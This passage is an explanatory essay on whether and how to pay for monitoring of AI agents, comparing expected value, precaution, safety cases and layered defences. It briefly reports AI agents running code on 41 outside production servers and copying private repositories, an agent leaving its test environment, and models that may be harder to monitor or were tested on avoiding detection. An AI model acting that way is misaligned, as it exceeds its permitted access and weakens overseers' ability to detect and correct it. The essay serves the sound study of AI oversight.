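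Saving transcripts costs far less than having another model read all of them as they are written, so a company that mainly wants a record to investigate afterwards can store everything and pay for analysis only when something goes wrong. Storage reduces privacy, since it keeps conversations that users may have thought nobody would read. Human review reduces it further. In the invented case, people would read an extra 500,000 exchanges a year, nearly all of them harmless.

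The objection that some of the harm falls on outsiders is harder to answer. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four of its private code repositories, while OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. A developer that counts only its own losses will buy too little monitoring. Suppose it would bear a tenth of the $10 million, and the event rate is 1 in 50 million. The monitor is then worth $0.001 per exchange to the developer, half its cost, but $0.01 to everyone combined, five times its cost. Liability for the full harm, or a legal requirement to monitor, could close that gap.

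But that argument applies to any measure that protects outsiders, so a developer still has to weigh monitoring against the others. If $20 million of monitoring takes the place of better isolation for test environments, outsiders may end up less safe. OpenAI calls alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, its primary way of preventing harm, and monitoring an additional layer. The developer's accounts also leave out the effects of monitoring on users whose conversations reviewers read or whose work a false alarm interrupts.

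### Fewer alarms or fewer problems?

A monitor can do harm by making a company too confident. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% halves the share of events that get through. But if the company responds by running twice as many dangerous tests, the same number of events get through as before, and the company has also paid for the monitor.

A model may receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because it is harder to monitor, and the number of flags can't show which. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well behave better, and other OpenAI tests point the same way. OpenAI notes that its evidence on reduced monitorability comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection.

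The size of the simulation doesn't help much in estimating how often catastrophes happen. Even 54,000 tasks without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 18,000. After releasing the model, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Using AI to check the alarms can add to false confidence. The METR investigation relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the analysis was often wrong or overconfident or left out key details (Fortune, 2026). A monitor can still be useful for raising an alarm even if nobody should trust its explanation, so Fortune goes a bit far in taking this as a reason to doubt whether monitoring a model's reasoning works. Noticing that one agent has left its test environment is easier than reconstructing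 what a large group of agents did over several days.

### Expected value and precaution

Expected value gives a clear answer when the harm is $10 million, but it becomes less helpful as the harm grows. If an event would cost $10 trillion, the invented monitor is worth buying even if it prevents only one such event in 250 trillion exchanges, and no test or record could show that the true rate is lower. The same is true of almost any other measure with a small chance of helping. A company with a limited budget can't buy them all, and the calculation can rank them only by guesses about very small probabilities.

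People who favour precaution think a decision shouldn't rest on such guesses. They argue that when the probabilities are unknown and the worst outcome is unacceptable, one should protect against that outcome first, and whoever creates the risk should have to show that it is small.

The strictest version of this idea is the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Oddly, this rule rejects the monitor, because the monitor could still miss the event, and that would be as bad as having no monitor and cost $0.002 more. Maximin favours measures that rule the event out, such as not running the agent at all.

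A milder version compares options at the highest event rate that the evidence can't exclude. If that rate is 1 in 10 million, the simple monitor lets through $0.10 of expected harm per exchange. The costlier one lets through $0.05 and costs $0.002, so a cautious company would buy it. But somebody still has to decide which rates to take seriously, and at 1 in a billion the costlier monitor wouldn't be worth buying.

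Precaution can also count both for and against a monitor. A month's delay to a model might hold back work on defending hospitals against hackers, and paying for a monitor might take money from research that would have prevented a different disaster. Considering only the worst case of running the agent leaves out these harms. So precaution seems most convincing when the burden of protection is small compared with the harm, and when the money wouldn't otherwise protect against something equally bad.

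Precaution and expected value often lead to the same decision. Suppose pausing a run costs $50,000 and would prevent $10 million of harm if the event is real. Pausing then has the higher expected value whenever the chance of a real event is above about 0.5%. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause unless they can show the alarm is false is therefore close to an expected-value rule, though it sounds precautionary.

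### From one monitor to a safety case

Some developers and researchers now want to judge all the protections together, using a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where accidents can kill many people. In 2024, Anthropic proposed that an AI safety case should ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe, though it accepted that a mathematical guarantee probably isn't achievable.

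OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most capable models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It treats full safety cases as a goal, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

A monitor that passes the break-even test might still leave the total risk too high, in which case the company shouldn't run the agent even with the monitor. OpenAI has acted on this kind of reasoning. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

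Several layers of protection can also make a very low risk easier to demonstrate. Showing directly that fewer than one event in a million gets through would take about three million trials without a failure. If three layers fail independently, each has to stop only 99% of events, which a company can show with about 300 such trials per layer. But if a single flaw has even a one in 1,000 chance of making all three fail, it accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk, and a fourth layer with the same flaw would hardly reduce that risk.

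The company that built the layers is badly placed to judge whether they share a flaw. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover all internal use, would detect an agent acting against the company, and can themselves be trusted. Their first pilot is with OpenAI.
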